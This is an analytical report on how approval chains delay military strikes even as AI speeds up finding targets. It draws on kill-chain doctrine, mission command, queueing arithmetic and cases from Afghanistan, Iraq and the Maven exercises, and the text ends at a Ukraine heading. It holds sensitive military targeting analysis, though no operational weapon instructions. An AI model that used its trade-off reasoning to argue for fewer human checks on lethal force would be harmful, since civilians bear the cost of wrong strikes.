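# Human Judgement and Decision Delay in Military Autonomous Systems

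## What do decision latency, command and delegation mean in a military force?

Armed forces use software to find targets, sort intelligence and propose actions, and some weapons can carry out parts of an attack without a person steering them. In most cases, somebody must still give permission before a weapon fires. Decision latency is the time from when a force needs a decision to when an authorised person or system makes it. A long wait can let a target escape or a threat arrive, but it can also give somebody time to notice a mistake, such as an ambulance wrongly identified as a target.

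In a hypothetical case, an infantry platoon of thirty or forty soldiers flies a small drone ahead of its advance. Within seconds, the drone's software marks a vehicle under some trees as a probable missile launcher. The platoon leader has no weapon that can reach it, so the request to strike goes to the company, then to the battalion, then to the brigade, whose artillery is in range. But the vehicle is beside a farmhouse. The brigade's staff estimate how many civilians the shells might hurt, find the number higher than their commander is authorized to accept, and send the request on to the division. The request is still awaiting a decision long after the software marked the vehicle, and the drone's battery is running down.

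Most of these pieces exist. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine. A typical strike there with one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. This chain is much shorter than the one in the invented case, so the same kind of software can support either a quick decision or a slow one.

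An echelon is a level of command. Above the platoon and company come the battalion (several hundred soldiers), the brigade (a few thousand), the division (ten thousand or more) and the corps. A front-line leader is a junior officer or non-commissioned officer who leads a unit or crew in contact with the enemy, like the platoon leader who sent the request. That request went up to the division because of its collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm an attack will cause. Militaries often use these estimates to decide which rank must approve an attack.

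### The kill chain and the power to approve

US doctrine, as explained in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain. A sensor detects something (find). Analysts or software identify it and locate it precisely enough to hit (fix), and sensors keep following it (track). Staff then choose the effect they want and the weapon to produce it, check the restrictions and obtain approval (target). An order goes to the weapon's operator (engage), and sensors observe the result (assess). If the sensors lose the target during the wait for approval, the staff may have to fix or even find it again.

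In the invented case, the software speeds up the find and fix steps, but the request is held up in the target step. According to the doctrine, this can be the longest of the six steps because it includes so many requirements: the law of war, the no-strike list, the collateral damage estimate, and the match between weapon and target. Software may shorten the work in this step, but it doesn't reduce the time a request waits for a colonel to finish another call.

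Two kinds of permission govern the use of force. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, against whom and with what approval force may be used. Engagement authority is the power to approve the use of a weapon against a particular target or class of targets. The rules might allow attacks on missile launchers in general, while a platoon leader still lacks the authority to approve an attack on a particular launcher.

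Who has the authority to engage a target depends largely on whether the attack was planned. The U.S. Air Force draws up a daily tasking order over the 72 to 96 hours before it takes effect. Once the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services in an operation, has approved the planned missions, authority passes down to the crews who fly them. A pilot who reaches a planned target already has permission to attack, and the slow deliberation took place days before. Unplanned targets go through a process called dynamic targeting, which may have to finish in minutes. The joint force commander can delegate authority for these targets to the air component commander, who can pass it to the director of the air operations centre or to the head of its combat operations division. For certain sensitive targets, authority may stay above the joint force commander.

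The doctrine recommends giving authority to whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the weapon's operator. It also notes that when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, the crew may complete the target and engage steps without a lengthy approval. The length of the chain therefore depends partly on where commanders choose to place authority and partly on who controls the sensor and the weapon.

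### Command, control and delegation

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by rank or assignment. Command includes responsibility for what those subordinates do or fail to do, and only a person can hold it, not a headquarters. Control means regulating forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intended, largely by sending directions, receiving reports and making adjustments. For example, a brigade commander exercises command by deciding that the enemy's launchers must be out of action by noon and accepting a certain risk to achieve that. The staff exercise control when they move a gun battery, clear the airspace and pass the coordinates.

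Delegation means giving a subordinate the authority to make decisions in a specified area. According to the manual, it reduces the number of decisions made at higher echelons and the response time at lower ones. Commanders also name the decisions they will keep for themselves.

Commanders who delegate authority remain responsible for everything their subordinates do with it, and the subordinates answer to them for how they use it. In the invented case, a division commander who let brigades approve such strikes would save the time of one referral but would still have to answer for the farmhouse. This gives senior officers an obvious reason to keep approvals to themselves, even when doing so delays decisions.

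### Mission command

In mission command, superiors state the purpose and limits of a task and subordinates decide how to do it. This depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation must achieve and why, which guides subordinates when their orders no longer fit the situation.

The idea is usually traced to Prussia. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers looked for a way to command large armies spread over long distances. They concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Their method, *Auftragstaktik* (roughly, mission-type tactics), gave a subordinate a goal, resources and a time limit, and let him decide the rest. Officers were expected to act on what they saw, even against earlier instructions. Prussia practised the method in three wars between 1864 and 1871, and the German regulations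 of 1888 codified it. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought that a commander who kept intervening in person gained very little, took over other people's work and soon had more than he could do.

*The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) traces mission command to more scattered American origins, from Civil War generals to officers who studied how outnumbered German forces fought on the Eastern Front. Slow communication also played a part. According to the U.S. Army, its 1905 field regulations said, "An order should not trespass on the province of the subordinate," and warned against detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change on the way. The warning addressed decision latency in an army that had no battlefield radio.

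Interest in mission command revived after Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control had failed to keep up with events, according to Jensen and Kwon. General Martin Dempsey, then the most senior US officer, published a white paper on mission command in 2012, and a wave of new doctrine followed. The US Army at first replaced the term "command and control" entirely with "mission command", which confused people, and its 2019 manual separated the two again. NATO has made mission command its overarching command philosophy (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026), and the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand forces also say they follow it.

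In practice, Western militaries differ considerably in how they apply the principle, according to research cited by Hepworth and colleagues. General Stephen Townsend, who led the US Army's training and doctrine command while it revised the manual, conceded that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*.

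In the 2019 manual's account of mission command, subordinates, as far as possible, report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. This is the manual's most useful point about decision latency, because a slow headquarters doesn't delay subordinates who can act without waiting for approval.

But mission command does not by itself give anyone the right to fire or settle who may approve a strike. Under the manual, commanders should fit the level of control to the situation, weighing factors that include the rules of engagement, the level of risk and the degree of legal and ethical ambiguity. An army can therefore let a platoon leader choose the route, formation and time of an attack while a division keeps the authority to approve shelling near houses.

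### Advice, approval and autonomy

Discussions of military AI often treat systems as alike even when they leave very different decisions to people. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticises the routine use of related terms as if they meant the same thing. The example of the launcher under the trees helps to distinguish them.

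A decision-support system sorts information or recommends targets and actions, but it leaves the decision to a person and does not fire weapons itself. The drone's recognition software is one example, and a program that ranked the launcher above other targets and proposed a battery to hit it would be another. Jensen and Kwon imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose algorithms suggest places to engage the enemy and whose platoon leaders then refine those suggestions.

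Other weapons need approval for each attack. A munition might circle overhead and steer itself into a launcher, but only after an operator has selected that launcher as the target. US policy classifies such a weapon as semi-autonomous.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, classes a weapon as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. For example, an officer might launch a munition with instructions to attack any missile launcher in a given valley during the next hour, and it would find one and strike it. The definition depends on what the operator does, so two identical airframes can be classified differently if their software differs.

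CSIS extends that logic, arguing that software which assigns targets and directs other weapons should also count as an autonomous weapon system once it can do so without an operator, and that people still think only of drones. This is a fair point, because a program that begins as decision support can become an autonomous weapon system when somebody removes the approval step. The vocabulary is imprecise even within the CSIS paper, which reports that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

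A human is "in the loop" if they must approve each action, and "on the loop" if they watch the system and can stop it. Horowitz (2025) stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, though officials often cite such a rule.

If a person in the loop is slow to decide, the attack waits and the launcher may drive away, whereas if a person on the loop is slow, the attack goes ahead even if there is a farmhouse nearby. An autonomous weapon that nobody supervises attacks without waiting for a person, but somebody still has to decide to activate it, and that decision has to account for whatever the weapon might encounter. A person's presence does not guarantee much judgement either, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can reduce approval to a keystroke.

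Hepworth and colleagues think the debate focuses too much on control. They argue that direct human control sacrifices the speed for which militaries want autonomy and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. They would have people command machines as they command subordinates, through intent and limits. Their own comparison suggests that the analogy holds only in part. They rate machines as able to meet the principle of risk acceptance but not that of mutual trust, and answer "yes and no" for understanding, intent, orders and initiative. A platoon leader who understands why the brigade wants the launchers destroyed might also understand why a particular launcher should not be hit that day, but a munition probably would not.

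### Two kinds of bureaucratic delay

Complaints about military bureaucracy mix two kinds of delay. One is the months or years a defence ministry takes to buy, test, review and field a system. The other is the minutes or hours a unit waits for permission to use a system it already has.

A recent Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons deals with both. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the corrected version, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued and which is dated November 5, 2026. Much of the memorandum concerns slow approvals for buying and fielding, including which lawyer receives a completed legal review. It also requires senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone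 work.

Shortening one wait may not shorten the other. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that in September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general, partly because the acquisition system was not keeping pace with technology. If the new command delivers drones in half the time, the request about the launcher will still take as long to get from platoon to division. The two waits can also affect each other. A ministry that fields a weapon on condition that a senior officer approves every shot has already determined part of the later delay.

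Decision latency in an attack is the time spent waiting for permission to use a weapon. One question is whether this wait cancels the time that AI saves in finding targets and proposing actions. Another is whether engagement authority should rest with the leader nearest the target or with a commander several echelons up. The invented launcher example can't answer either question, because most of the approval chain would disappear if the launcher were parked in an open field within reach of the platoon's own weapons.

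## How can approval steps cancel the time that AI saves?

Hypothetical times for the launcher under the trees show how much delay a chain of approvals can add. Finding the launcher and preparing the attack takes 60 minutes, three headquarters then take 10 minutes each to approve it, and the strike takes another 10, for a total of 100 minutes.

Software then cuts the 60-minute stage to 3 minutes, making it 20 times faster. The whole attack still takes 43 minutes, so it is only 2.3 times faster. Approvals now take 70% of the total time, up from 30%, although no approver has slowed down. The last column of the table shows the effect of replacing the three headquarters with one local commander, who needs five minutes.

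| Stage (minutes) | Before AI | With AI | With AI and one local approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and prepare | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Approve | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Strike | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 43 | 18 |

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented it in 1967. If one stage takes up a share p of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/k) times faster. Here p is 0.6 and k is 20, so the process becomes 2.3 times faster. Even if preparation were instant, approval and flight would still take 40 minutes, so the process could never become more than 1/(1 − p), or 2.5, times faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to teams of AI agents, where the part that extra agents cannot speed up is human thought about unfamiliar problems.

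Public statements about military AI tend to describe the stage that has become faster. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote the remark and add that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used a targeting system called Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. That comparison is of staff numbers, so it is little evidence of how much sooner anyone gave permission to fire. The time humans take to make the final decisions limits what the faster processes can achieve.

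Faster weapons face the same limit. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) points out that even hypersonic missiles depend on deliberate targeting cycles and established command authority. In the example, a missile that arrived in one minute instead of ten would cut the total time from 43 minutes to 34.

The sums are correct only if each stage starts after the previous one ends, but stages can overlap. Wang (2026) makes this point about chip design in *Between Spark and Silicon*, where producing a design, showing that it is acceptable and building it overlap in time. Military staffs can overlap their work too. If the three headquarters reviewed the request at the same time, the attack would take 23 minutes, even if nobody decided faster.

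AI also increases the share of total time that a shorter approval saves. Before the software arrived, replacing three approvals with one local approval would have cut the total time by a quarter, from 100 minutes to 75. Afterwards, the same change cuts it by more than half, from 43 minutes to 18.

### Targets that leave

Each minute of delay matters because the launcher may drive away. Suppose launchers stay for 20 minutes on average, and their chance of leaving in the next minute is the same however long they have been there. The chance that one is still in place after t minutes is then exp(−t/20), which falls by about 5% of its value each minute.

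With the software and three approvals, the attack takes 43 minutes and the chance is 12%. With only one local approval, it takes 18 minutes and the chance is 41%. The software still helps when three approvals are required, because without it the attack takes 100 minutes and the chance is below 1%, about 17 times lower. But the approvals limit any further gain. Even if preparation took no time, the chance would rise only to 14%.

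Air forces worried about this long before today's software. In 2003 the US Air Force wanted to strike mobile targets in under ten minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003). At ten minutes, 61% of the launchers in the example would still be there, though the strike alone uses up the whole allowance. General Leaf, an Air Force officer, told the magazine that the key was to eliminate "time that is administrative in nature". Leaf wanted to pass data directly from machine to machine, which would free people for work that machines could not do and leave the judgement with them.

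The chance of hitting a target in time depends on how much the kill chain's length and the target's period of vulnerability vary, as well as on their averages. *Modeling Kill Chains Probabilistically* (2020) uses probability distributions for both times, so planners can estimate the likelihood of success and how much time saved at each step would add to it. According to the paper, analysts often compare one fixed estimate of each time instead. With fixed estimates, a launcher that stays for 20 minutes always escapes a 43-minute chain and never escapes an 18-minute one.

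This is an improvement because fixed estimates and simple averages can both mislead. If a launcher crew drills to leave exactly 15 minutes after firing, approval in the sixteenth minute comes too late, and any further delay makes no difference. If the three approvals together took 10 minutes on half of all occasions and 50 minutes on the rest, the average would still be 30, but the overall chance of reaching the launcher in time would be 18% instead of 12%, because the quick approvals would raise the chance more than the slow ones would lower it.

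Delay can also help the shooter. *Some Weapon System Survival Probability Models*, an older operations research paper, treats the chance that a shot succeeds as falling over time because the target may move, or rising because the attacker locates it better. Delay may be worth the risk of losing the target if the attacker spends the time refining the target's coordinates, but leaving an approval request in an inbox has no such benefit.

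### Approvers with a queue

The example so far has one launcher, but AI can also help a force attempt more tasks in the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* presents this as the usual counterpoint to Amdahl's law. For a military, it means finding more targets, and somebody has to approve each one.

A single approver who takes five minutes on average to decide a request can handle 12 an hour. If requests arrive at random, decision times follow an exponential distribution, and the approver takes requests in order, the mean time from request to decision is 1/(12 − arrivals per hour) hours. That is 10 minutes at 6 requests an hour, 20 minutes at 9, and 60 minutes at 11. At 12 or more, the backlog keeps growing for as long as requests arrive at that rate. Software that raises the number of targets from 6 an hour to 11 therefore makes the average approval take six times as long.

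Each request may also become harder to decide. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that AI will raise both the tempo of operations and the complexity of decisions. If the average decision grew from five minutes to six, the approver's capacity would fall from 12 requests an hour to 10. With nine requests arriving each hour, each would then take 60 minutes on average instead of 20, including the wait.

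Waits also grow when some decisions take much longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, study offices in which AI writes drafts and people check them. They use a standard formula that finds the average wait by multiplying how close the reviewer is to full capacity, how much the cases vary, and how long the average case takes. Suppose nine requests in ten take two minutes and the tenth, the one beside a farmhouse, takes 32. The average is still five minutes, but at 11 requests an hour, the mean time from request to decision rises to about two hours, because the easy requests behind a hard one have to wait for it. Putting hard cases in a separate queue would keep them from delaying the easy ones.

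A better sensor can lead to fewer successful strikes if the extra requests lengthen the approval queue and more launchers leave before they can be hit. Suppose one local approver handles every request in turn, even if the launcher has already left. At 6 requests an hour, 35% of the launchers are still there when the strike arrives, so the force hits about 2.1 an hour. At 11 requests an hour, the share falls to 13% and the force hits about 1.4 an hour, a third fewer, even though the software has found almost twice as many targets.

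That result holds only if the approver wastes time on launchers that have already gone. *Modeling and Analysis of Uncertain Time-Critical Tasking Problems (UTCTP)* (Gaver, Jacobs and Samorodnitsky, 2003) presents a better model, built for the US Office of Naval Research. Targets arrive at random, each vanishes after a random time, and any target that vanishes while waiting leaves the queue. Overload therefore leads to lost targets rather than an endlessly growing backlog.

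With 11 requests an hour, 20-minute stays and decisions that take exactly five minutes, the formula gives a 78% chance that a target is still there when the approver turns to it. If staff left vanished targets in the queue, the chance would be about 44%. Removing them can therefore recover much of the loss without changing who decides, provided that sensors keep watching every target that awaits a decision. At 24 requests an hour, twice what the approver can handle, the chance drops to 46% even if vanished targets are removed.

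Adding approvers also reduces delay. Under the simple queue's assumptions, a second approver working from the same list cuts the mean time at 11 requests an hour from 60 minutes to about 6. Delegating to several brigades has a similar effect because it adds people who can decide requests. A division that wants to keep the authority could shorten the delay in the same way by giving a second officer on its own staff the power to approve.

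### When is a faster decision better?

A local commander who decides in five minutes may make more mistakes than three headquarters that take thirty minutes. Suppose that 10% of the strikes a local commander approves are wrong, compared with 4% after senior review. Experiments would have to measure how often people actually err under time pressure. Out of 100 launchers, 41 strikes arrive in time with local approval, of which about 37 are right and 4 wrong. With senior review, 12 arrive in time, of which about 11 are right and fewer than one is wrong.

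Local approval thus produces roughly 25 more right strikes than senior review, but also 3.6 more wrong ones. It has the higher expected value unless the harm from a wrong strike is more than about 7 times the benefit of a right one. Above 9 times, local approval does more harm than good on average. Above 24 times, senior review does too, and the force would do better not to strike.

A commander might accept a threshold of 7 for a lone vehicle in open country, where the most likely mistake is wasting a shell on a wreck or a decoy. Few would accept it near the farmhouse, where a wrong strike could kill a family. The threshold changes a great deal with how long the target stays, as the next table shows.

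| Average stay of the target | Still there after 18 minutes (local approval) | Still there after 43 minutes (senior review) | Senior review is better if a wrong strike costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 17% | 1% | 8.5 right strikes |
| 20 minutes | 41% | 12% | 7.1 right strikes |
| 1 hour | 74% | 49% | 3.6 right strikes |
| 2 hours | 86% | 70% | 1.8 right strikes |
| Does not move | 100% | 100% | nothing: it is always better |

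The argument for speed therefore applies to fleeting targets. For a bridge or a headquarters building, the extra 25 minutes have almost no downside and remove more than half of the errors.

Gaver and colleagues reach a related conclusion by letting the time spent on each target vary. In their model, a longer effort is more likely to succeed but also more likely to outlast the target, so there is a best amount of time, which is never zero. The effort includes fixing the target's location and checking that friendly and neutral people are out of range. In one set of results, doubling the rate at which targets leave reduces the best time only from 0.80 to 0.67 units, while the chance of success falls from 85% to 74%. A more fleeting target therefore justifies somewhat quicker work, but not dropping the checks. They also count only successes, and adding a penalty for hitting the wrong thing would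 lengthen the best time wherever more checking prevents wrong strikes.

The comparison between local and senior approval leaves out several things that could reverse it:

- **Correlated errors.** Three headquarters that look at the same drone image, with the same label from the same software, may all make the platoon leader's mistake. Wang warns of this with AI systems that check each other's work, since repeating a flawed check does not add confidence as independent trials would. If senior review were also wrong 10% of the time, the delay would buy nothing.
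- **Overload.** The 4% is unlikely to hold for a tired approver with forty requests waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo show that as a queue grows, a rational reviewer lets more doubtful items through unchecked, because time spent on one delays all the others.
- **Mistaken targets that stay.** A farmer's lorry has no reason to flee after 20 minutes. If real launchers leave and misidentified vehicles do not, 100 requests produce 10 wrong strikes under local approval and 4 under senior review, and the threshold falls from 7 to about 4. Senior review then comes off worse on a different measure, since about 26% of the strikes it allows are wrong, against 21% for local approval. The wait has filtered out the real launchers.
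- **Escalation.** A wrong strike near a border can start a larger fight, and no fixed multiple of a right strike captures that. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, recommends that militaries assess the quality of decisions and how well they can control escalation.
- **The option to wait.** The arithmetic counts every launcher that leaves as a loss, but a drone may be able to follow it to a place with no farmhouse. On the other hand, a launcher that is about to fire costs far more to miss than one that is merely parked.

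The last of these probably matters most in practice. A commander who can keep watching doesn't have to approve or refuse right away. Better sensors make watching more useful, so they can weaken the case for rushing.

### Is speed the right aim?

Much of the military enthusiasm for speed goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force officer and theorist who described wartime decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). In the popular version, whoever completes the loop faster wins. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that, under operational pressure, human judgement is increasingly treated as a bottleneck to remove when it should be a safeguard.

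In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) argues that the popular version of the OODA loop leaves out what Boyd cared about most, which was orientation. Orientation is the sense that people make of what they see, drawing on experience, culture and new information. It shapes both what they notice and what they decide. In the invented case, a faster loop would bring the vehicle to the brigade's attention sooner, but somebody would still have to understand that a launcher parked beside a farmhouse may be there because the enemy wants the brigade to shell the farmhouse.

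Critics quoted by Johnson think Boyd's loop lacks empirical support and has little use outside air combat, for instance in an insurgency or a nuclear crisis. Johnson replies that Boyd meant it as an analogy, not a tested theory. That defence is reasonable, but it means nobody can use the loop to work out how many minutes of review a target deserves. The queueing models are more useful for that question, although they represent human thought more crudely.

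In a passage that Johnson quotes, Boyd wrote that the cycle lengthens at higher levels of command, and that the quick rhythm of the lower levels has to fit inside the slower rhythm above if the force is to stay coherent. On this view, a division that takes half a day to reconsider its plan is working properly. The delay becomes a problem when a platoon's request about one vehicle has to wait for the division's cycle.

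Johnson also warns that tactical leaders under pressure to decide quickly may act against what political leaders want, such as by retaliating in another domain. This risk counts against faster decisions because it makes a wrong strike more harmful. But it isn't an argument for long approval chains, since Johnson thinks that mission command can speed up the loop by reducing the need for senior officers to manage details. Some of Johnson's other claims, about what machines cannot do in unfamiliar situations, are based on the AI of 2022 and are now dated, but the point about orientation does not depend on them.

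Yi (2026), a former South Korean army officer, makes a more practical version of the objection in *The Kill Chain Has a Thinking Problem*. Yi holds that judgement is the bottleneck in modern command because valid considerations can conflict. For example, a model may predict that the target will move while the rules of engagement still require positive identification. Software that combines everything into one picture tends to resolve such conflicts without showing the commander what it set aside. Yi wants systems that keep the conflict visible and show who has the authority to act next. But Yi also says that when a decision must be made within five seconds, rigid hierarchies cause the delay they were supposed to prevent.

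Both halves of that position fit the arithmetic, because an approval includes both thinking and waiting. If each of the three ten-minute approvals consists of three minutes of judgement and seven minutes of waiting for the right officer to become available, removing the waiting shortens the whole attack to 22 minutes with every reviewer still in place. The chance that the launcher is still there rises from 12% to 33%, not far below the 41% under local approval. If the error rates stay at 4% and 10%, senior review is now the better choice whenever the harm from a wrong strike is more than about 1.7 times the benefit of a right one, down from 7 times. In this example, waiting accounted for most of the case for moving the decision down to the local commander.

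## Where does the time go in real operations?

In the 1991 Gulf War, the slow step was finding the target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before American pilots could locate them. So quicker permission to strike would not have helped. Permission was the slow step in the 1999 Kosovo war, because more than a dozen countries voted on what to bomb and took an average of 14 days to approve a fixed target.

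### Afghanistan, 2001

The best-documented case of approval delays offsetting faster technology comes from the first months of the war in Afghanistan. Lambeth's *Air Power Against Terror* (2005) describes how an approval bottleneck at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that ran the war, caused forces to miss many brief chances to attack. New sensors and communications had cut the time needed to get target data to a shooter from hours or days to, in many cases, less than ten minutes, but the overloaded approval process often used up the time saved.

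Officers complained about slow approvals while the fighting in Afghanistan was still going on. Ricks's *Target Approval Delays Cost Air Force Key Hits* (Washington Post, November 2001) reported that Air Force officers believed they had had senior Taliban and al-Qaeda members in their sights as many as ten times in six weeks, without getting clearance in time. In Erwin's *Air warfare tactics refined in Afghanistan*, a senior Air Force official said that crews could identify a target and launch a precision weapon within 10 minutes, but that the decision to attack could take hours or days. A three-hour decision would account for about 95% of the total time.

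These accounts rely heavily on airmen, who wanted more freedom to strike. Some senior leaders at CENTCOM reportedly thought the airmen were trying to fight a private air war. The count of ten also depends on what the officers believed at the time, and a missed strike leaves little evidence of who was in the vehicle. The accounts are good evidence that permission was slow, but weaker evidence of the delay's consequences.

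Lambeth attributes part of the delay to habit. For ten years CENTCOM had enforced a no-fly zone over southern Iraq. It typically carried out about one strike a week there, and the air operations centre asked permission for almost everything. CENTCOM then ran a full war in much the same way, from a headquarters in Florida eight time zones away from the operations centre in Saudi Arabia.

Other delays had better reasons. The Bush administration set strict rules of engagement to avoid killing Afghan civilians. CENTCOM marked out zones for attacks on targets that appeared without warning, but still required crews to ask before striking inside them because friendly Afghan fighters and American special forces were often close to the enemy. Someone had to locate those people before a strike, whichever echelon made the decision.

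An attack could be much quicker when the person who could see the target already had authority to approve the strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002) describes a strike on Taliban troops and tanks massed on a ridge. An American forward air controller, who directs aircraft from the ground, could see them and already had authority to approve strikes on tanks in that area. The controller measured the target's position with a laser range finder, and the command centre passed the coordinates to a B-52 bomber above the clouds. The whole attack took 19 minutes.

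Even so, 19 minutes is almost twice the Air Force's own ten-minute goal. Delegation had removed the longest delay, which was waiting on a request, so most of the time presumably went on measuring the position, passing it along and preparing the bomber to attack.

A data link can shorten the time a pilot takes to find the target. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Leaf, the officer who wanted to eliminate administrative time, compared two training flights. British pilots who followed spoken directions, landmark by landmark, needed about 10 minutes to find the target. American pilots with a basic data link needed less than one. Leaf also pointed out that no data link will produce a nine-minute attack if the aircraft is 20 minutes away. Crews over Afghanistan avoided some of the flight time by taking off before they had targets, which *An Air War Like No Other* (Grant, 2002) reports happened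 80% of the time.

Poor coordination also caused delays. In Operation Anaconda, a battle in the Afghan mountains in March 2002, many aircraft crowded into the airspace above one valley, and planners had not worked out in time how to keep them apart. Controllers had to restrict the directions from which aircraft could attack, which often slowed the response to soldiers calling for help. Earlier, a staff decision had slowed the search for targets. CENTCOM's staff were reluctant to send the JSTARS radar aircraft, which can track vehicles over a wide area, and it did not arrive until late November 2001, when the heaviest part of the air war was nearly over.

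### Iraq, 2003

By the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the air operations centre had a team on duty day and night for time-sensitive targets, which must be hit quickly before they disappear or do harm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World Special* reports that aircraft sometimes struck emerging targets in as few as five minutes. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2003) says strikes could take as little as twenty minutes but usually took closer to an hour. StrategyPage, a commentary site, doesn't give sources for its figures, but an hour is more believable as a typical time than five minutes, which was a best case.

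The team worked quickly without skipping checks. Stutz (2003), in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, explains that it had to estimate the risk to civilians before each strike and then look for a way to reduce it, such as using a different weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* says the team also consulted other planners in the centre before any attack was approved. One operations director could then contact forces in the field directly. In one case, the centre sent a B-1 bomber, already returning from a planned mission, to hit a leadership target elsewhere in Iraq.

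Both accounts come from military public affairs offices, so they are unlikely to describe failures at length. They suggest why the process was faster in Iraq than in Afghanistan. Many of the people who had to check a target worked in the same centre, around the clock, and an attack could use an aircraft that was already flying.

The team handled few targets by today's standards. Air Force Magazine (2003) counts 156 time-sensitive targets in the campaign, of which 102 were classed as weapons of mass destruction targets, 50 as leadership targets and 4 as terrorist targets. Investigators later found no stockpiles of these weapons in Iraq. Some of the 102 may have been worth hitting for other reasons, but the fast process probably sent aircraft to places that were not what the planners thought.

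Pilots recall waiting longer for clearance to engage in later years, even though sensors and radios had improved. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment by a former Army aviation officer, gives pilots' estimates of five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. These figures come from memory rather than logs, but a wait that may have grown twelvefold is hard to blame on equipment. Steckler attributes such differences to how restrictive the environment was.

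### What did Scarlet Dragon measure?

The most quoted claim about AI and targeting also uses the 2003 team as its benchmark. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practise the whole sequence from finding possible targets to firing at them, starting with simple simulations and ending with live rounds at practice targets. Maven uses computer vision to pick out images for analysts to review, then sends a strike request through the chain of command for approval.

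For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the development exercises. Probasco reports that the corps's 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 cell of more than 2,000. If that cell typically needed an hour per target, the corps may too.

The other famous number, 1,000 decisions an hour, is a goal. Army leaders hope firing units will one day make that many good decisions, including decisions to dismiss a target. One person would have to decide every 3.6 seconds. Twenty people sharing the work equally would each have 72 seconds per target. An approver who takes five minutes per target, like the one in the queueing example, gets through 12 an hour, so the Army would need at least 84 such approvers.

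Two more figures are widely quoted. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on Maven, said in 2024 that he could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with the software, compared with 30 without it. The Army said it cut sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds at Project Convergence, a 2020 experiment in the Arizona desert. The table lists both alongside the Scarlet Dragon figures.

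| Reported figure | What it counts | Does it include the wait for permission? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people instead of more than 2,000 | Staff needed for the same performance | No, it is not a time |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Targets chosen or dismissed (a goal) | It includes decisions, but not the time a request waits |
| 80 targets an hour instead of 30 | Targets that one officer signs off | Only that officer's own share, which falls from 2 minutes to 45 seconds |
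| 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes | Time from sensor to shooter in an experiment | Only as far as the experiment required it |

O'Callaghan's figure is the most useful for decision latency because it concerns a person giving approval. However, an approval rate doesn't include the time targets spend waiting before or after that step. An officer can sign off 80 targets in an hour even if each one took all morning to reach the officer's desk, and some may need another signature afterwards.

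Exercises are also limited as evidence because a practice target on a firing range has no civilian homes next to it, and an officer who approves the wrong target loses little. Maven probably does shorten approvals, because staff no longer have to retype a request or telephone around for a decision. According to Probasco, the process without Maven is manual and inefficient at every stage, including seeking and granting permission. But we can't tell from live-fire exercises how much of that time would still be saved in a town full of civilians.

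According to Steckler, an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the Maven programme, said that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If the official's figure is right, staff could process about 15 times as many targets as the force hit, so something later in the process must have limited the number of strikes, whether aircraft, munitions, approvals or a decision that the other targets were not worth attacking.

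### Ukraine and Russia

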